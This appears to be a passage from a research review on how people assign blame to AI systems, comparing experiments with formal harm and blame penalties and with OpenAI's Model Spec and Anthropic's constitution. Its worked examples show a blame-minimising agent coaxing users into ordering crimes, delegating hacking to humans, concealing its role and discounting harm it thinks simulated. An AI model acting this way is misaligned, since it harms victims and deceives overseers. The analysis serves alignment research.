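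*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts, and people lose money. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them, and how much blame it deserved. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

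In the first study, with 50 participants, the user asked the AI to make money and the AI decided by itself to hack the accounts. Participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. The second study, with about 160 participants, varied the AI's autonomy. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the user received more blame (87) than the AI (47). The AI's blame was 74 when it chose only the means and almost the same, 73, when it also chose the goal.

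The third study, with another 160 participants, swapped the roles of the AI and the human. The table gives the average blame for each role.

| Role | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the accounts | 57 | 87 |
| Hacks the accounts on the other's orders | 47 | 87 |
| Asks the other to make money, and the other decides to hack | 26 | 50 |
| Decides to hack after being asked to make money | 74 | 94 |

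In every role, the AI received between 20 and 40 points less than a human did.

The formulas do not produce this pattern. When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 40 points more blame than the AI, but they rated the losses about equally unlikely without the user (24) and without the AI (22). If we treat these ratings as probabilities and assume the losses were certain with both involved, the outcome-based blame is 0.76 for the user and 0.78 for the AI. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for both if either could have prevented the losses alone.

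Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as having little freedom to disobey, whereas a human who follows such an order has chosen to. The formulas could reflect this only if we removed refusal from the AI's list of options, which would be a mistake for a model that can refuse.

When the AI chose the means itself, the ratings fit outcome-based blame better. Participants rated the losses as much less likely without the AI (19) than without the user (41), and blamed the AI more.

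### Avoiding blame by delegating

An agent that minimised assigned blame could exploit these differences. Suppose the stolen money is worth 6 to the agent, the blame penalty has a weight of 10, and 100 points of blame count as 1. The agent scores 0 if it stays out of the crime.

| What the agent does | Assigned blame | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the accounts on its own initiative | 0.74 | −1.4 |
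| Orders a human to hack them | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| Hacks them on a user's orders | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| Asks a human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 0.26 | 3.4 |

The agent would not hack the accounts on its own initiative but would on a user's orders, so it has a reason to coax the user into giving the order. It would do even better by setting a vague goal for a human who is likely to break the law. If the losses were certain with the agent's involvement and impossible without it, its outcome-based blame would be 1 in every row. Getting involved would then score −4, so the agent would stay out.

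These figures are only an illustration, since the ratings come from different groups of people and concern one fictional crime. The low blame in the last row may also depend on what participants thought the AI knew, because they rated its foresight of the losses at only 32 out of 100. An agent that picks a suitable human may foresee the losses very well, and outcome-based blame includes this foresight because the agent computes that blame from its own probabilities.

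Assigned blame also depends on whether anyone finds out. If the agent has a 0.5 chance of hiding its part in the crime, its expected score for hacking on its own initiative rises from −1.4 to 6 − 3.7 = 2.3, so it hacks. Secrecy does not lower outcome-based blame or expected harm.

Whether delegation shifts responsibility seems to depend on who receives the order. Carro and Lagnado compare their results with an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, in which one human instigated an act and another carried it out. Participants in that experiment generally regarded the person who carried out the act as the actual cause. By contrast, responsibility does not shift away from a user who gives an AI explicit orders, or from a human who takes orders from an AI.

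Another study, also with 160 participants, split the AI into a language model that plans the hacking and a separate tool that carries it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and the user's at 28. The user's blame was 50 when the AI was a single system.

Carro and Lagnado connect this drop to a finding that people hold each agent less responsible when several agents overdetermine an outcome, so that it would have happened without any one of them. Chockler and Halpern's measure also falls in such cases. But participants thought the losses unlikely without the model (24) and unlikely without the tool (21). Both were therefore needed, and dividing the AI in two should not reduce anyone's degree of responsibility. If people do spread blame over a system's parts in this way, a company could make its users look less responsible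 just by describing its product as several components.

The remaining study added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests show that the AI can attack banks, but the developer releases it anyway to beat its competitors, and a user then orders the hacking. Participants rated the developer's blame at 78 and the AI's at 49, close to the AI's rating of 47 when the story did not mention a developer. In the other version, the developer never runs the tests and the user asks only for money. Participants gave the developer similar ratings for causality and blame in both versions. This suggests that they considered failing to test about as bad as ignoring the results, although the user's request also differed between the versions.

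Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, mainly when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed the ratings of the AI. Participants seem to have divided responsibility among the humans and judged the AI separately. Neither Shapley shares nor the degree of responsibility treats humans and machines differently in this way.

Other experiments that Carro and Lagnado review had mixed results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. In two, people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers. In another, they blamed a robot less than a human who made the same farming decision, and in one on healthcare there was little difference. Malle and colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for failing to make the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma. An agent that minimised assigned blame might therefore intervene in a dilemma like the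 trolley problem even where people would forgive a human for standing by. A harm penalty with inaction as the default would instead push the agent towards standing by.

### Who people blame for a late arrival

In the bank stories, each party makes one decision. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg) studied a human and an AI who take turns driving a car to work. The human knows which roads are closed, the AI knows where traffic is heavy, and neither knows about accidents. Partway through the journey, the AI asks whether to switch drivers, and the human decides. Fifty participants watched 16 simulated journeys that all ended in a late arrival, and rated how responsible the human and the AI were on a scale from 0 to 100.

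Tsirtsis and colleagues predicted the human's responsibility with the formula

responsibility = α₁ + α₂E + α₃S + α₄ES

where S is the probability that the opposite decision would have got them to work on time, and E is how strongly one would have expected that decision, given what the human believed. The numbers α₁ to α₄ come from fitting the formula to the ratings. S is a counterfactual probability, and resembles the passive responsibility that Parker, Grandi and Lorini define. E allows for the human's limited knowledge, much as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blame depends on an agent's beliefs.

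The predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings for the 16 journeys, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model based on how long the human had driven. For the AI, the simpler model did better. The time the AI had driven predicted its ratings with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a model that also considered what would have happened without the AI's help.

The evidence that counterfactuals matter is weaker than the first correlation suggests. The journeys formed eight pairs that looked the same except for a traffic spot, which determined whether the opposite decision would have succeeded. Participants rated the human about 6.5 points more responsible when the opposite decision would have succeeded, but the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 13.8, which includes zero. Participants also differed in what best explained their judgments of the human, which was the time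 spent driving for 21 of the 50 and the full formula for only 3.

The result for the AI needs similar caution, because its average ratings varied little between journeys. But if people do judge an AI by how much it drives, an agent that minimises assigned blame has a reason to let the human drive. Suppose people blame the AI for a late arrival in proportion to the share of the journey it drove. The AI knows a clear route and would be late with probability 0.2, while the human would be late with probability 0.8. Driving the whole way gives the AI an expected assigned blame of 0.2, and handing over at the start gives it none. Outcome-based blame ranks the two options better, with 0 for driving and 0.6 for handing over.

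### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI and Anthropic use ratings, but they also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents give guidance in words rather than formulas, so matching a passage to a penalty requires interpretation.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five core values is to minimise harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

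Accounting for foreseeable consequences is compatible with either a harm penalty or outcome-based blame, since both depend on what the agent expects to happen. It also leaves open whether a model should compare those consequences with doing nothing or with the best alternative. A large enough reward can outweigh any penalty with a finite weight, but not a firm boundary. If the boundary covers the act itself, it also prevents the agent from accepting a harmful job on the grounds that a rival would do it anyway.

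*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a new note in the Model Spec that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. In the customer-records example, a model that may not wipe the records itself may not tell an obedient assistant to wipe them either. This rules out a path-specific penalty that ignores every effect on other agents. The note's implications are less clear for a shopkeeper who sells a burglar a tool, because he is not using the burglar to get around a restriction. An earlier version, introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), includes precautions against facilitating harm, which are closer to the shopkeeper's case.

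Another new rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without such a rule, an agent whose harm penalty uses its own probabilities can discount harm that it thinks is probably simulated. Suppose a task worth 2 to an agent would destroy a company's records as a side effect, the loss counts as a harm of 1, and the penalty weight is 10. An agent that is 90% sure it is in a simulation expects a harm of 0.1, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1 and goes ahead. If it must treat the loss as real, it scores 2 − 10 = −8 and declines. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the main effects may be just as real.

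The same revision lets users explicitly override a broader principle about controlling and communicating side effects, which used to be a root-level rule that only OpenAI could set. This resembles letting the user lower the weight on side effects in a harm penalty. That is reasonable when the user bears the loss, but a user who profits from a task may be too willing to accept losses to others, whose protection then depends on the remaining root-level rules. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Anthropic's model Opus judged it to make no practical difference.

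When a decision is the user's own, OpenAI wants the model to point out overlooked consequences and then let the user decide. The model should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually want as a choice the user has already made. A medical agent that followed this rule would explain the risks of treatments 1 and 2 and let the patient choose, which fits the argument that patients should set their own harm weight. The rule does not help the farmers below the reservoir, because they are not giving the instructions.

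### Limits on conduct and goals for the world

The shutdown examples showed that a penalty can limit an agent's own conduct or give it a goal about what everyone else does. OpenAI mostly chooses limits. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. The models instead follow a chain of command that determines whose instructions take priority.

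This is closer to a harm penalty with inaction as the default than to outcome-based blame for a broadly worded outcome, because it gives a model no reason to police other agents. But the models have some duties to act. According to Mowshowitz, the new version tells models to support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and to report evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight. A harm penalty would come closest to this if its default were reporting to the operators instead of inaction.

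Some of the strongest language in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concerns OpenAI rather than its models. The October 2025 version begins with "red-line principles" on human safety and human rights, which OpenAI commits itself to upholding. These appear in an overview written mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines are the same in the new version. A company can respect such a principle by changing what it trains or whom it serves, but a model in the middle of a task can do neither.

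Mowshowitz's main criticism is that several considerations support the same answer in many of the new examples, so a model cannot learn from them what to do in hard cases. The same problem would arise if a designer used examples to teach an agent one of the penalties. An agent that wipes a company's records when nobody else would have is penalized under all the measures of harm and blame. If an agent has seen only such cases, it cannot tell which measure to follow when a rival is waiting to wipe the records instead.

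### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic publishes a longer document, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants its model Claude to have and, according to the company, plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules for action. The contrast resembles Glover's distinction between judging people and judging actions.

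A third-party summary, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, lists four considerations for avoiding harm: probability, counterfactual impact, severity and benefit. These are close to the components of harm-penalised utility. Probability and severity together give an expected loss, counterfactual impact compares that loss with what would otherwise have happened, and benefit is weighed against the harm.

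Counterfactual impact is the most important consideration when someone else would have done the same thing. A model that gave it full weight would accept many jobs that a model penalised for its own contribution would refuse. But it is one item on a list of considerations with no assigned weights.

The term could also refer to either of two penalties, depending on how impact is measured. A penalty based on the death rate, which is the same for treatments 1 and 2, would match outcome-based blame, while one based on comparing what happens to each patient would match a harm penalty.

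According to the same summary, Anthropic considers the risk of Claude being too cautious just as real as the risk of it being too harmful. A harm penalty cannot account for the risk of overcaution if refusing is the default. The designer would have to include the value of helping in the task reward, or make helping the default for ordinary requests.

### Whether models follow their rules

A written rule affects what a model does only if training succeeds, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) measures such mismatches in 16 models from six developers, using more than 100 of the developers' own statements about how their models should behave. A program writes prompts to test each statement, and the developer's own model judges the answers. Even by this minimal standard, the tests found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The models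 date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

Three versions of the records example could show which penalty a model's choices resemble, which a test of compliance with written statements does not. In the first, a client offers the model a fee of 2 to wipe the records, which are otherwise safe. In the second, the fee is the same, but a rival is certain to wipe them if the model declines. In the third, another agent is certain to wipe them unless the model stops it, and stopping it reduces the model's reward by 2. The penalties predict four different patterns of choices if the penalty weight is 10, the reward includes only these gains and losses, and the default is to do nothing.

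| Penalty | Wipes the records with no rival | Wipes them when a rival otherwise would | Stops the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm | no | yes | no |
| Outcome-based blame | no | yes | yes |
| Path-specific harm, leaving out the rival's response | no | no | no |
| Probability of being a cause | no | no | yes |

The last column tests for omission bias, the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than an equal or greater harm one fails to prevent. Both harm penalties produce this bias when the default is to do nothing. An agent with either penalty refuses a fee of 2 to destroy the records, but will not give up 2 to save them.
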